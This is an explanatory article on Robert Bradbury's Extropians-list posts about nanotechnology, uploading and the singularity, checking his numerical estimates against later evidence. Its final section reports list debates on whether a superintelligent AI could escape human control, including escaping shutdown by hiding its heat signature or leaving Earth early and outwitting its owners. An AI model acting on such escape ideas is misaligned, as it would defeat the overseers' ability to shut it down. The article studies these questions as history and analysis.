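# Robert Bradbury on the Extropians list: his posts on the singularity, uploading and nanotechnology

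## Who was Robert Bradbury, and what was the Extropians list?

Robert J. Bradbury (1956–2011) was an American programmer, biotechnology entrepreneur and writer on the far future. He is best known for the Matrioshka brain, an imagined computer made of nested shells around a star, each shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it. He did much of his thinking in public, in emails to the Extropians discussion list. The Extropy Institute, a small transhumanist organisation, ran the list. Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. His posts cover molecular machines, the transfer of minds into computers, and what would happen once something much cleverer than people existed.

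### Career

Bradbury worked at the database company Oracle in its early days and knew its chief executive, Larry Ellison, best between 1982 and 1987. *Oracle's Ellison seeking Fountain of Youth* (Marshall, 2001), a newspaper article about Ellison's spending on ageing research, described Bradbury as a Harvard dropout who knew little about the field but whom Ellison had "installed" to run a company called Aeiveos. A list member reposted the article, and Bradbury answered it point by point.

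Bradbury (2001) explained in *CORRECTIONS* that there were two companies. He had founded Aeiveos Corporation in 1992, and it never took Ellison's money. Aeiveos Sciences Group was a partnership between that company and Tako Ventures, Ellison's private fund. Bradbury wrote that he had the right to appoint most of the partnership's board for about 86% of the time it operated. He was not a neutral witness, but he was in a position to know who owned the companies, and Marshall's version rests on unnamed observers. Bradbury did not correct the remarks about Oracle and Harvard.

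The partnership studied the genes of people who live past 100. Its advisers included the established ageing researchers George Martin and Steve Austad. The business plan needed a backer who could wait far longer than usual for a profit, and in late 1997 Tako stopped investing. Ellison then set up a foundation to pay for similar work, and Bradbury called his reasons a mystery. Bradbury estimated that Ellison would have to spend ten times as much as the US government's institute on ageing for a decade to match Bradbury's own commitment as a share of wealth.

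According to the futurist writer George Dvorsky's obituary, *Remembering Robert Bradbury* (2011), Bradbury was treating ageing as a solvable problem as early as 1991, and he attributed it to genetic defects, poor biological programming and inadequate repair. Dvorsky also describes a 2006 paper in which Bradbury and the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that advanced civilisations would probably pursue efficient computation, stay compact and be very hard to detect. He adds that several of Bradbury's technology ventures did badly, and that Bradbury died suddenly of a stroke at 54.

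Bradbury developed the Matrioshka brain idea in the years just after the Ellison money ended. His manuscript on it grew out of a discussion in late 1997 and is dated July 1999. He later attributed it to a wish to explore the limits of computing. When a list member praised the paper that December, Bradbury (1999) warned in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* that it was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. The same caution applies to his emails, which he wrote even faster.

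### The list and its members

The movement began with a magazine called *Extropy*. Max More, then a young philosopher, and a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow brought out 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *The Extropian Creed* (2000). The magazine's readers became the core of the email list, which started in 1991. Conferences followed from 1994. The 1997 conference in San Jose, which Chislenko (1997) advertised in *EXTRO-3*, devoted one day to the future of the body and brain and the other to "future infrastructure".

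"Extropy" was coined to mean the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and extropians as people who seek to increase it. In practice that meant enthusiasm for life extension, nanotechnology, space settlement and thinking machines, and usually libertarian politics. Goertzel, a sympathetic critic, thought the mixture of technological optimism and hostility to government set the group apart from other transhumanists.

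Bradbury fitted that description loosely. In August 1999 a member complained that the list had once been openly anarcho-capitalist, in favour of markets without a state, but had since softened its position. In *Re: Transhuman List Blatant Commentary*, Bradbury (1999) replied that capitalism is a way of distributing scarce resources, and asked how it would work in an age of abundance. He added that freedom was a noble idea, but "not if they allow grey goo to consume the game board". Grey goo is the list's name for self-copying machines that run out of control and eat everything. He preferred to think of extropians as an amoeba spread over many dimensions, with no fixed doctrine.

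*Extropians By Subject*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages, or more than 50 a day. The surviving archive of the old list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo. According to *a double feature on the extropians*, the last three are the likely candidates for the unknown inventor of Bitcoin. When a newcomer found too much talk of giant computers and too little of daily life, Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Extropy in the personal sphere*, granted that the list was "fairly esoteric" at the time.

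Anders Sandberg wrote from an address at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and shared Bradbury's interest in the physical limits of computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer, was on the list by 1996. By 2000 he was designing a "seed AI", a modest program that could make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code. Eugen Leitl posted from a university address in Munich and knew the chemistry of molecular machines. Lee Corbin and Dan Clemmensen took part in the same discussions.

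### The vocabulary

Members used acronyms that could confuse even regulars. In an August post titled *Re: AI Researchers: Are They Evil?*, Bradbury (1999) asked people to spell out their acronyms now and then because he could never remember what "IA" meant. It stood for intelligence augmentation, which means making existing human minds more capable, for example by linking brains to outside computers. Another acronym, "SI", stood for superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human.

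The main idea connecting these discussions was the "singularity", a term that the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had given its current meaning. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create "entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and that the resulting change would rival the rise of human life on Earth. On the list, the term meant the point at which such an intelligence transforms the world faster than people can foresee. One way to reach it is a hard takeoff, or "sharp takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days, hours or less. A person could believe in the singularity but doubt the hard takeoff, and much of the argument on the list was about that difference.

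The list took its idea of molecular machinery from the engineer Eric Drexler. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the assembler famous, a proposed molecular machine that builds objects atom by atom, including copies of itself. His later *Nanosystems* (1992) gave calculations for such devices, and Bradbury quoted it as a reference work. Assemblers were still hypothetical when the list discussed them. In 2000 Leitl described the general class of devices to a puzzled reader as systems with sensors, motors and control logic all made of molecular parts. Leitl (2000) wrote in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that the most promising material was rolled-up sheets of graphite, "but we can't make these in a controlled way yet".

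Uploading means transferring a human mind from the brain to a computer. People often pictured it as a single scan followed by a copy. Bradbury favoured "evolved uploading", in which a living person gradually adds external hardware to the brain.

Computronium is matter arranged to compute as well as possible. Darling's *Matrioshka brain* describes it as material engineered at the atomic scale to process information. Bradbury used the word for more than one material. He thought the best one would depend on the working temperature, with diamond or titanium carbide suiting some conditions and superconductors others.

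### What survives of the discussion

The first years of the list are missing from the public record. Harvey Newstrom, a longtime member, explained in 1999 that the early list had admitted only people who paid, had forbidden them to pass posts on, and had kept no archive. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Because those posts are missing, the public archive can't be used to check Bradbury's account of where the Jupiter brain came from. He traced the idea, a planet-sized computer that his own design was meant to replace, to the private list and "most probably" to a member named Perry Metzger.

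Public copies of the messages begin in 1996. Wei Dai hosts one mirror, and at least one other exists, so readers can compare the texts of posts that appear in both, such as Bradbury's *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (July 1999). The old list later had technical trouble, and its members moved to a new one, extropy-chat, whose public archive starts about a year and a half after the old archive stops. Most of the web links in the old messages are dead, which particularly affects Bradbury's posts because he often ended them with a list of links.

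The earliest of his posts traced so far is *Alzheimer's & cryonics*, which he sent from a Moscow State University address on 16 February 1999. The latest traced post on the old list is *Re: Nightline comments on AI*, from 20 August 2002. He was still writing on extropy-chat on 28 May 2004, when he posted *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*. He may well have posted before the first of these dates and after the last. This account of his views rests on a selection of his posts, and a remark he made only once should carry little weight.

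Message dates also need care. Those in the August 2000 index run from 1996 to 2036, presumably because some members' computer clocks were wrong. In March 2000 Bradbury warned the list that his next six to eight messages were up to six months old and blamed his computer. In *Re: ExI-LIST: warning regarding subsequent posts*, Sandberg (2000) took this as permission to send some overdue replies of his own. A header gives at best the date a message was sent, and Bradbury may have formed the opinion in it six months earlier.

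### How he argued

Bradbury tended to answer questions with numerical estimates. In March 2001, list member J. R. Molloy asked how small a device could hold everything on the web if particles inside the atom could serve as switches. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, took an atom as 10⁻¹⁰ metres across and a proton as 10⁻¹⁵. Cubing the ratio of 10⁵ gives 10¹⁵ proton-sized cells in the space of one atom. He put all the information in the world at 12,000 petabytes, called that about 10²¹ bits, and concluded that it would fit in the space of about a million atoms, roughly the size of a large protein.

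He made a slip here. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ eight-bit bytes, so 12,000 petabytes is about 10²⁰ bits, and the answer should be nearer 100,000 atoms. This doesn't affect his point, since either volume is smaller than a virus. Many of his estimates are good to within a factor of ten or so, and are useful when an error of that size wouldn't change the conclusion.

He also told Molloy that he had never called such a device feasible. He disliked "anything that smells like magic physics", meaning proposals with no known example of such engineering, and would leave them until every other approach had run out. When Molloy suggested that things can always get smaller, Bradbury answered that physics sets hard limits on how much information a given space can hold.

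A year later he described his rule a little differently. Richard Steven Hack had objected that talk of spreading one mind over a large region was hand-waving. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Uploading*, replied that he generally postulated "real technologies based on current laws of physics", which is a looser test than asking for an existing example. He then proposed scattering every neuron in a brain through the solar system and replacing the synapses with laser links. No one has engineered anything like that, though no law of physics forbids it. He mostly worked by the looser rule, and he needed it because assemblers would fail the strict one.

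He supposed that one could calculate how far apart the neurons could be before thought slowed down, but he didn't do the calculation. As a rough estimate, a chemical synapse takes about a millisecond to pass on a signal, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a brain could spread over an area the size of a small country and still think at its normal speed. If it spread across the orbits of the planets, signals would take hours to cross it, and it would think more than ten million times slower. Bradbury conceded that nobody knew how much of human thought depends on the exact timing of signals, and this is the main weakness of the scheme.

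Bradbury opens the same message by advising members to let posts build up for 24 hours, so that people in Europe, Asia and the Americas have all had time to post, and then to answer several people at once. He goes on to set Hack's views beside those of Leitl, Yudkowsky and another member, Mike Lorrey. This makes his posts rich, but there is some risk that readers will misunderstand a colleague's position, since he often sums it up in a single line of his own.

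He could be blunt. Dvorsky recalled that he never avoided saying things that might offend. He was also quick to correct himself. On 2 December 1999 he told the list that he had credited the wrong physicists that morning with the theory of heat in computing. The classic paper was by Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. "Having kicked myself sufficiently", Bradbury (1999) went on in *Reversible computing & MBrains* to answer a challenge from Wei Dai. Dai argued that computers should avoid erasing anything, sit together in one cold sphere, and send their unwanted bits elsewhere, perhaps to the edge of a black hole.

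Bradbury called the black hole idea very interesting and admitted that he had not thought of it. He argued against the single sphere by quoting *Nanosystems*, according to which a cubic metre of Drexler's mechanical computers, running at a billion cycles a second, would give off about 10¹² watts, more than any cooling system could remove. That is the output of a thousand large power stations. Bradbury concluded that nobody could build a cubic metre of computronium that would run for long. But the figure rules out only a solid cubic metre of that design at that speed. Wei Dai had in mind a machine that erases little information and runs slowly, which would give off far less heat.

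## Did he expect nanotechnology, uploading or superintelligence first?

Bradbury usually expected nanotechnology first and superintelligence soon after it. He thought uploading could come before superintelligence if chemists learned to make molecular computers before anyone built an assembler. He set out this reasoning in August 1999. Within a year he also argued that a shortage of designs would slow progress after the first assembler, which fits badly with his original rapid timetable.

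### Two possible orders

On 4 August 1999 Bradbury answered a message addressed to Yudkowsky, apparently from Paul Hughes, who favoured augmenting humans over building AI. Hughes had complained in *IA vs. AI* that this put him in a minority on the list. According to the message, Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence before nanotechnology destroyed everything.

That was a fair summary. In a post the next day, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted self-copying weapons three months after the first assembler, shields against accidental grey goo after a year, and uploading only after four years. He expected the US government to confiscate the technology, and thought the result would be a dictatorship or a war. He thought an AI was just as dangerous as a weapon but could have a conscience, so he wanted the AI first.

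Bradbury thought this order unlikely, because "Nanotech creates the SI." A superintelligence could run on conventional chips, but by his estimate it would take 10²⁴ processors like Merced, which Intel was then developing, and they would draw all the power of the Sun and use most of the silicon in Venus. These figures are roughly consistent. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, or 400 watts per processor, and Venus has enough silicon for somewhat under a kilogram per processor. Without molecular machines, taking a planet apart would require either a very long time or a government programme to build self-copying factories of ordinary size.

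Bradbury used "SI" to mean something with the computing power of 10²⁵ human brains, built from the material of the solar system. In a message of 15 March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) asked for a much smaller machine, with at least 10¹⁷ operations a second and 10¹⁴ bytes of memory, which by his own figures is about one human brain. Rebuilding the solar system plainly requires nanotechnology. Yudkowsky cared about a program cleverer than people, which might not require it, and Bradbury's argument doesn't settle that case.

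In Bradbury's first branch, someone builds a diamondoid assembler before molecular electronics works. He left implicit that the assembler would copy itself and that the copies would turn raw matter into computers. He expected this to go from nothing to superintelligence level in "a few weeks to a few months", after which that much simulation capacity would quickly solve uploading. He called the assembler "the hard step" because, on this picture, the rest is mostly copying. Uploading could still come first, but only with a huge investment in it and perhaps a deliberate slowdown in building the superintelligence.

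He did not explain how he arrived at weeks or months. As a rough check, an assembler weighing 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms would have to double about 140 times to match the mass of Venus, which would take a little over three weeks at four hours per doubling. Pulling Venus apart against its own gravity would take about five days of the Sun's entire output. The sunlight that falls on Venus would take millions of years to supply that energy, so the machines would first have to build collectors in space. The timetable is therefore physically possible, but only if someone has already designed everything the assemblers will build.

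In the second branch, chemists first make molecular electronic computers whose parts assemble themselves. People would then have enough hardware to run an upload but no easy way to turn the solar system into an SI, so uploading would come first. They would still need a way to read a mind out of a brain. A method Bradbury named in 2002, slicing a frozen brain and scanning it at a resolution of 5 to 10 nanometres, would do this without an assembler.

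### Leitl's case for AI first

Leitl agreed that molecular hardware was coming but thought AI would use it first. *The race between Nanotechnology and AI* (Leitl, July 1999) argued that people could breed a superhuman AI much more easily than make an upload. An upload would need either a cleanly preserved brain and a destructive scan, or between a million and a billion tiny machines working inside a living skull.

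Leitl returned to the point on 1 September, writing that any serious enhancement of humans would require uploading and that everything short of that was "comparatively insignificant". He also held that AI coded by hand would never matter. He thought programmers should instead set up a simple program that could evolve and let it develop at high speed, since evolution had produced minds without understanding them.

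Bradbury replied the next day that a completely top-down approach to AI did look questionable. But he wanted to keep a human in the loop, with a living brain evolving alongside an external system that generated programs for it. Without human feedback, he suspected, a program might become good at something that nobody would recognise as intelligence. He granted that exponential improvement might require uploads, but thought nanobots and fast links to outside computers could achieve a good deal before then. Brain implants already showed that such links were possible, but they lacked bandwidth.

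He also argued that nobody would build a world for uploads to live in while there were no uploads, and that nobody would upload without such a world. Brains already existed, he reasoned, so people had a reason to start work on connecting them to computers.

Leitl replied within hours that a useful implant would be hard to make even with nanotechnology, because it meant putting something like a million wires into the brain, a floating ball of jelly. An adult brain would also need drugs to restore the flexibility it had in infancy. He argued that by the time anyone could make such implants, factories could make building-sized blocks of molecular circuitry, and somebody would surely use them to run an AI.

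Leitl had the stronger argument on this point, and Bradbury's August post supports it. If an SI follows the first assembler within months, people have hardly any time to improve themselves with nanobots first. Bradbury could expect augmentation to come first only if molecular electronics arrived before the assembler, or if progress after the assembler was slow.

The two also disagreed about which research to fund. Leitl favoured brain vitrification, which cools a brain into a glass-like solid without damaging ice crystals, so that someone might revive or scan it later. Bradbury told him that unless he was older than he looked, or very pessimistic, work on augmentation would help him more. Leitl accepted the description and said that where survival was at stake, planning for the worst case was the only prudent course. He wanted a plan in case no technology arrived in time, while Bradbury was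 considering which one probably would.

### How uploading would work

Bradbury's "evolved uploading" began with ordinary devices. In March 2002 he suggested picturing a mobile phone moved inside the ear and voice box, then given more bandwidth. In June he described a later stage to Christofer Bullsmith, a sceptical newcomer to the subject, and recommended starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*, in which a robot surgeon with finely branching fingers replaces a conscious patient's brain bit by bit with a computer simulation.

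In the version Bradbury outlined, nanobots sit at the synapses, the junctions between neurons. A net of optical fibres runs through the whole brain and connects the nanobots to a data port. As more of the mind moves out, the original brain matters less. Eventually the death of the body would be like "losing a tooth". He called this "outloading", to distinguish it from scanning a frozen brain.

His main engineering worry was heat. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had suggested a wireless link, but Bradbury doubted that the brain could get rid of the heat it would produce. He gave no figure. The brain produces about 20 watts and has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. If there were one nanobot per synapse, and together they could safely add a tenth to that heat, each could use 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. At Landauer's theoretical minimum, this is enough to erase several million bits a second, so the scheme isn't hopeless.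 But real electronics uses far more energy per bit, and radio transmitters would have to run on the same power.

Bradbury thought the information to be copied was the pattern of connections between neurons and the strength of each synapse. Two years earlier, in a discussion of frozen brains, he had guessed that repairers could destroy the contents of every cell, as long as they kept an accurate inventory, and then refill the cells from the genetic blueprint. He made an exception for molecules involved in strengthening synapses, because the patient might lose some recent memories if those were destroyed.

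The amount of data needed depends heavily on this assumption. Yudkowsky's figure of 10¹⁴ bytes for a human brain allows about one byte per synapse. A raw scan of a whole brain in cubes 10 nanometres across would produce about 10²¹ measurements, ten million times as many. If connections and their strengths are enough, nearly all of those measurements are redundant. Bradbury, Drexler and Kurzweil discussed cryonics and memory by email after a conference in 2002, and Darwin (2012) discussed their exchange in *Ray Kurzweil on Memory and Cryonics*. The editor's note to that article gives the opposing view, that memory is too fragile and transient to survive even when a preserved brain keeps its wiring.

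Bullsmith objected on philosophical grounds that a machine that behaved like him would not be him, and that destructive scanning would be a form of suicide. Bradbury answered that an exact duplicate of a person's information is that person until the two diverge. He also said that he became a slightly different person with every letter he typed, and that this didn't matter as long as his identity was continuous. His answers use two separate tests of identity, exact duplication and continuity. A copy that has run for an hour fails the first, and Bullsmith was asking whether it passes the second. Outloading partly avoids the problem because the brain's activity never stops and a second person need never appear.

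### "No nanotech before AI"

The speed of progress after the first assembler came up again in July 2000. In *No nanotech before AI*, Dan Fabulich (2000) pointed out that machines can already handle steel and concrete, yet nobody can leave a pile of both on a site and tell robots to build a skyscraper. He expected nanotechnology to be in the same position after the first assembler. He thought automating it could take a century unless an AI did the work, so nobody could beat AI in a race when "you have to use AI to cross the finish line."

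Bradbury had made a related point two hours earlier in another discussion. "Designs are going to be the constraint", he wrote, not assemblers. Even with a machine that could place trillions of atoms, somebody would have to specify the type and position of each one.

Yudkowsky joined Fabulich's thread the next day. He suggested that anything more complicated than raw diamond might need a group of engineers to assemble it carefully and watch for errors. He guessed that products would start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and fall in price tenfold each year. At that rate they would take six to nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram, the usual figure on the list for mature nanotechnology. Hanson said this gradual view was already popular among nanotechnology people at the US National Science Foundation.

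Bradbury agreed that the economic effects would be gradual. If assemblers arrived in 2010, the engineers who would run them were just entering high school, and he doubted that thousands of them were planning such a career. But he rejected the prices, arguing that nobody would pay millions of dollars a gram for nanocomputers when many ordinary computers could do the same work.

They disagreed more sharply about war. Yudkowsky feared that even automated production of raw diamond would give its owner superior fighter jets and, soon after, mass-produced nuclear weapons. Bradbury replied that the United States already had the best jets and seldom used them, and that diamondoid missiles would counter diamondoid jets. He put other countries 2 to 10 years behind the US, and asked where a new nuclear power would get its uranium unnoticed.

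Lorrey answered that last question fifteen minutes later. He wrote that a country could accept help with civilian nuclear power under the non-proliferation treaty and then withdraw at 90 days' notice. With molecular separators, it would not need large, expensive centrifuge plants, and a smuggler could hide a few separators in the glue of an airmail envelope. This is a good reply because Bradbury had assumed that inspectors would have something big to look for. Bradbury himself feared individuals. In *Nanotech Development*, Bradbury (2002) wrote in November 2002 that he had once wanted a personal assembler but didn't trust everyone else with one. He now preferred either government-run assemblers or tamper-proof ones that would make only certified products.

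Yudkowsky also worried that the military would classify nanocomputers and keep them from AI researchers, including his own Singularity Institute. Bradbury thought this unlikely. He expected Hewlett-Packard, IBM or Lucent to demonstrate prototype molecular computers within three to eight years, without needing an assembler. He thought any delay in reaching users would come from a lack of software that needed so much speed.

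### How hard was the design problem?

In January 2000 Bradbury noted that nobody had produced a complete atom-by-atom design for Drexler's assembler. He proposed Nano@home as a remedy. He hoped to persuade some volunteers who lent their home computers to SETI@home, a search for alien radio signals, to use them for molecular design instead.

By late 2002 Bradbury was talking about a timescale of decades. He wrote that a single nanobot has more than a thousand times as many atoms as a Boeing 767 has parts, and that electrical engineers had taken about 20 years to move much of their design work into software. He thought computers would be easier to design than nanobots because they consist largely of the same few units repeated. This again supports Leitl's view, because if design is the bottleneck, the hardware for an AI arrives well before the nanobots that outloading needs.

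Bradbury was more hopeful about the assembler itself. In March 2004 he recalled that Drexler and a colleague, Ralph Merkle, had needed a couple of months to design a device of 2,600 atoms that could serve as the tip of an assembler arm. Estimates for the whole arm ran from 4 to 8 million atoms. At the same rate the pair would have needed at least 250 years, but the arm is highly regular, and he thought graduate students with good software could design it, though he called this a "gut level evaluation". Once the arm was designed, he wrote, "the difficult part will be how to build it."

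### What became of the forecasts

Bradbury used Jim Von Ehr's 2010 date for diamondoid assembly as a premise, but the date was wrong. Von Ehr, who founded the nanotechnology company Zyvex, later predicted "rudimentary molecular manufacturing by 2020", according to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and that date has passed too.

Experimenters have now taken the first steps. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, uses. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. CBN reverses this by standing tall molecules on the surface and building on a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The operators remove the iodine, press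 the chip against the molecule and pull back. If the right bond breaks, the carbon pair stays on the chip.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed nine such pairs (18 atoms) in an X. They also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-atom chains. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, 84% to 97% of attempts succeeded, depending on the step. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) changed one atom in the molecule so that it pulled silicon atoms off the chip instead of leaving carbon behind. The altered molecule worked in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a warmer 77 degrees above absolute zero, and they used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

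This is real positional chemistry, and Merkle co-wrote all three papers, but it is very far from an assembler arm of several million atoms. Each carbon transfer uses up a molecule, and at 93% success per step, a run of 100 transfers would finish without an error less than once in a thousand tries. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Merkle helped to start, lists three further requirements: assembling finished parts, running millions of production lines at once, and designing the machines. It dates the first known attempt to describe a full experimental route to a nanofactory to 2025. The delay may be partly due to how little research was available to read. In the blog post *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a participant recalls that papers on building diamond-like structures this way stopped in 2011 and were replaced by patent applications.

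The forecast of molecular computers by 2008 also failed. Hewlett-Packard showed a 64-bit memory with molecular switches in 2002, but this was not a computer. Bradbury had complained in 2000 that nobody had an atomic-scale design for a nanocomputer. *Design Of A Molecular Field Effect Transistor (mFET)*, from May 2025, proposes a design for a single transistor made of 7,694 atoms.

Neither of Bradbury's branches has begun. AI has advanced on ordinary silicon chips, without assemblers or molecular electronics, which is closer to the order Yudkowsky wanted. Bradbury's warnings about missing designs and the difficulty of construction have proved much more accurate than the dates he used.

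He gave no date for uploading in these posts, and nobody has uploaded a person. The closest work so far follows his slice-and-scan route. In 2025 the MICrONS project, a large American research consortium, published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing roughly half a billion synapses. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, and someone would still have to turn a map of it into a working mind.

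## Did he think an AI could suddenly outgrow human control?

By 2002 Bradbury thought this was possible but unlikely. An AI would need hardware, and he expected the hardware's owners to notice what was happening and switch it off. He was much less sure that an AI would be benevolent.

### The hardware ceiling

In 1996 Dan Clemmensen predicted that the singularity would come within ten years. In January 2002 he admitted that the date was arbitrary, but still defended it. In one scenario he described, the world's computers are already good enough to support a superintelligence and only one breakthrough is missing. An individual or a small group could then produce a superintelligence without warning.

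On 26 January Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, replied that a software breakthrough would not be enough. He expected IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer to reach human level before 2006, but it would fill a room. An AI running on it could rewrite its own code, and he cited "Ray and Hans", evidently Kurzweil and Moravec, for the view that clever algorithms might yield a 10- to 100-fold gain. After that, unless assemblers already existed, the AI would hit "a ceiling that can't be breached" until humans supplied better hardware.

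This is a good argument against an overnight jump to the SI of his 1999 posts, which had the power of 10²⁵ brains. It is less reassuring about human control, because a mind a hundred times faster than a human researcher would do a century's thinking in a year, and that might be enough to outwit its owners while it was still below the ceiling.

Clemmensen also thought exponential change would not become obvious until the singularity was almost here. Bradbury answered that processor speed, data storage and bandwidth were following fairly predictable curves, and that sudden jumps tended to come early in a technology's life. He gave the example of research on how proteins interact. The company Cellzome had recently replaced slow laboratory work with robots and covered a third of yeast's proteins in about two years, and he expected no more huge jumps in that field. He thought most people would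 miss the singularity only because they did not know what to look for.

He expected small groups to have computers as powerful as a human brain by 2010–2015, which would make "self-evolving AIs" significantly more likely. He preferred 2016 to Clemmensen's 2006 as the year of the singularity.

### "Post Singularity Earth"

The argument resumed in May, when Lee Corbin asked how many tons the last 1% of the Earth would weigh. Bradbury (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, gave 6.48 × 10²¹ tons, but that is the weight of the whole planet. One per cent of it is 6.48 × 10¹⁹ tons, or about 6.5 billion tons for each of ten billion people.

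He mainly argued that an AI would have little reason to take material from the Earth first. Hollowing it out would remove its gravity, and therefore its atmosphere, and would still require cooling towers 100 kilometres high. He thought an AI would begin with carbon-rich bodies such as Titan and Triton, the largest moons of Saturn and Neptune, and leave iron-rich planetary cores until last. However clever it was, it would need time and energy to lift material out of gravity wells. He concluded that people would have "at least a thousand years or so of gradual adaptation", which made a hard takeoff questionable, at least "in the physical realm".

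Leitl (2002), in *Post Singularity Earth*, accepted that physics limits the rate of growth but thought Bradbury had underestimated exponential processes. He expected small asteroids to be consumed first and the Moon soon after, and wrote that "it will not take many years to dim the Sun". He also claimed that the Earth's surface and soil held enough fuel to transform the surface within days.

Bradbury replied, "If unopposed". He also doubted that an AI could work out how to make good computronium so fast. According to Drexler, atoms can fill a cubic nanometre in 10¹⁴⁸ different patterns, and no AI could explore more than a tiny fraction of them in a few days. Leitl answered that the design did not have to be optimal, and that physical constraints nearly determine the solution. Leitl was right about the search. A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and evolution found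 useful ones after trying almost none of them. But he thought that existing methods could produce computronium after about a decade of research, and AI still runs on conventional chips.

Bradbury and Leitl differed most over how much human opposition would matter. Bradbury (2002) told Corbin that an AI that had used up the available computers would have to add capacity faster than people unplugged it. He said he would oppose such an AI himself unless he could see that it served his interests, and he noted that humans are remarkably willing to sacrifice themselves for their tribe. Leitl thought none of this would matter because the gap in technology between the leading site, which he called the "hot spot", and everywhere else would be so large that the hot spot "completely rules the place".

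Leitl was describing the world after an AI has built up an enormous lead, while Bradbury was asking how it gets through the earlier period, when someone can still shut it down. Corbin answered that the people who had fed the AI from the beginning would almost surely cooperate with it as long as they believed it had not gone wrong, and that they would soon be unable to affect it much anyway.

### Would its heat give it away?

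On 14 May Bradbury (2002) described his "fundamental problem" with the sharp takeoff. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a mind that thinks very fast has to be compact. Such a mind would use a lot of energy and give off a lot of heat, and people would detect it and shut it down. He allowed that an AI might avoid this if it stayed hidden or got off the planet early.

For support he cited *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), a paper on grey goo by Robert Freitas, a researcher at Zyvex. Freitas calculated how quickly self-copying machines could eat every living thing on Earth. If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds, exponential growth alone would let them finish in a few hours. But he estimated that building each kilogram of new machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. Machines slow enough to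 warm the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months, and faster ones would give off more heat and be noticed sooner.

Corbin (2002) was not persuaded. He wrote that an ordinary office building could already hold a great deal of computing power, and that an AI might become so clever so fast that it could act before anyone responded. He also objected that Freitas was writing about nanotechnology, and that one could "scan the document in vain for 'AI'". Freitas does list artificial intelligence among several possible dangers in his introduction, but he analyses only replicators, so Corbin's objection is still valid.

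The numbers also support Corbin. Bradbury assumed that computronium could hold 100,000 human brain equivalents per cubic centimetre. Drexler's mechanical computers, which Bradbury had used in his 1999 argument with Wei Dai, would give off about a million watts in the same space. That is about 10 watts per brain, so a million brain equivalents would need 10 megawatts, roughly what a skyscraper draws. Warming the whole Earth by 4°C takes about 10¹⁶ watts, a billion times more. A satellite might spot a hot building, but it could not tell an AI from any other large computer centre.

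Freitas's paper is a better reply to Leitl. By its formula, machines that consumed all life on Earth in about a week would heat the surface to around 230°C, hot enough to set wood on fire and burn their own food supply. Far more efficient machines could escape this limit, but Freitas knew of no design for them. Bradbury also overstated the existing protection. He wrote that the detection systems already existed "to a certain extent", whereas Freitas was recommending continuous infrared surveillance of the planet as a new policy.

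### A thousand years or a few weeks?

The thousand years of adaptation is hard to reconcile with what Bradbury wrote in July 1999, when he and Leitl discussed dismantling Mercury for building material. Leitl was willing to assume nanotechnology but doubted that the planet's surface could absorb enough power to dismantle it in 11 days.

Bradbury (1999) offered several ways round the problem in *Planetary Dismantlement*. Collectors in space would beam energy down at a single wavelength, which receivers could turn into electricity with 70% to 90% efficiency. Some of the waste heat would soften the planet's rock, making it easier to take apart, and some would leave with the cargo. Radiators on tall diamondoid towers would get rid of the rest. Alternatively, the machines could vaporise the whole planet and let the vapour condense on cool surfaces far away.

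He put the average flow of material at 10¹⁷ kilograms a second. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, so moving all of it at that rate would take about 38 days. Doing it in eleven days would need a flow three and a half times as large. The Sun's total output over less than an hour and a half would be enough to lift all of Mercury against its own gravity, so the hard part, as with Venus, is building enough collectors.

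The two views might be reconciled. The 1999 figures describe how fast someone with mature nanotechnology could dismantle a planet if nobody interfered, while the 2002 remark is about how much time people on Earth would have to adjust. If an SI began with Triton and left the Earth until last, people here might have centuries.

But in 1999 Bradbury had favoured Mercury over the asteroids because exponential growth benefits from plenty of energy at the start, and Triton receives only about 1/900 as much sunlight as the Earth. Gravity wells and travel times also don't add up to a thousand years, since an unpowered trip from Neptune to the inner planets takes about 30. And if collectors did spread around the Sun within a few years, as Leitl expected, the Earth would go dark unless the SI left a gap for it.

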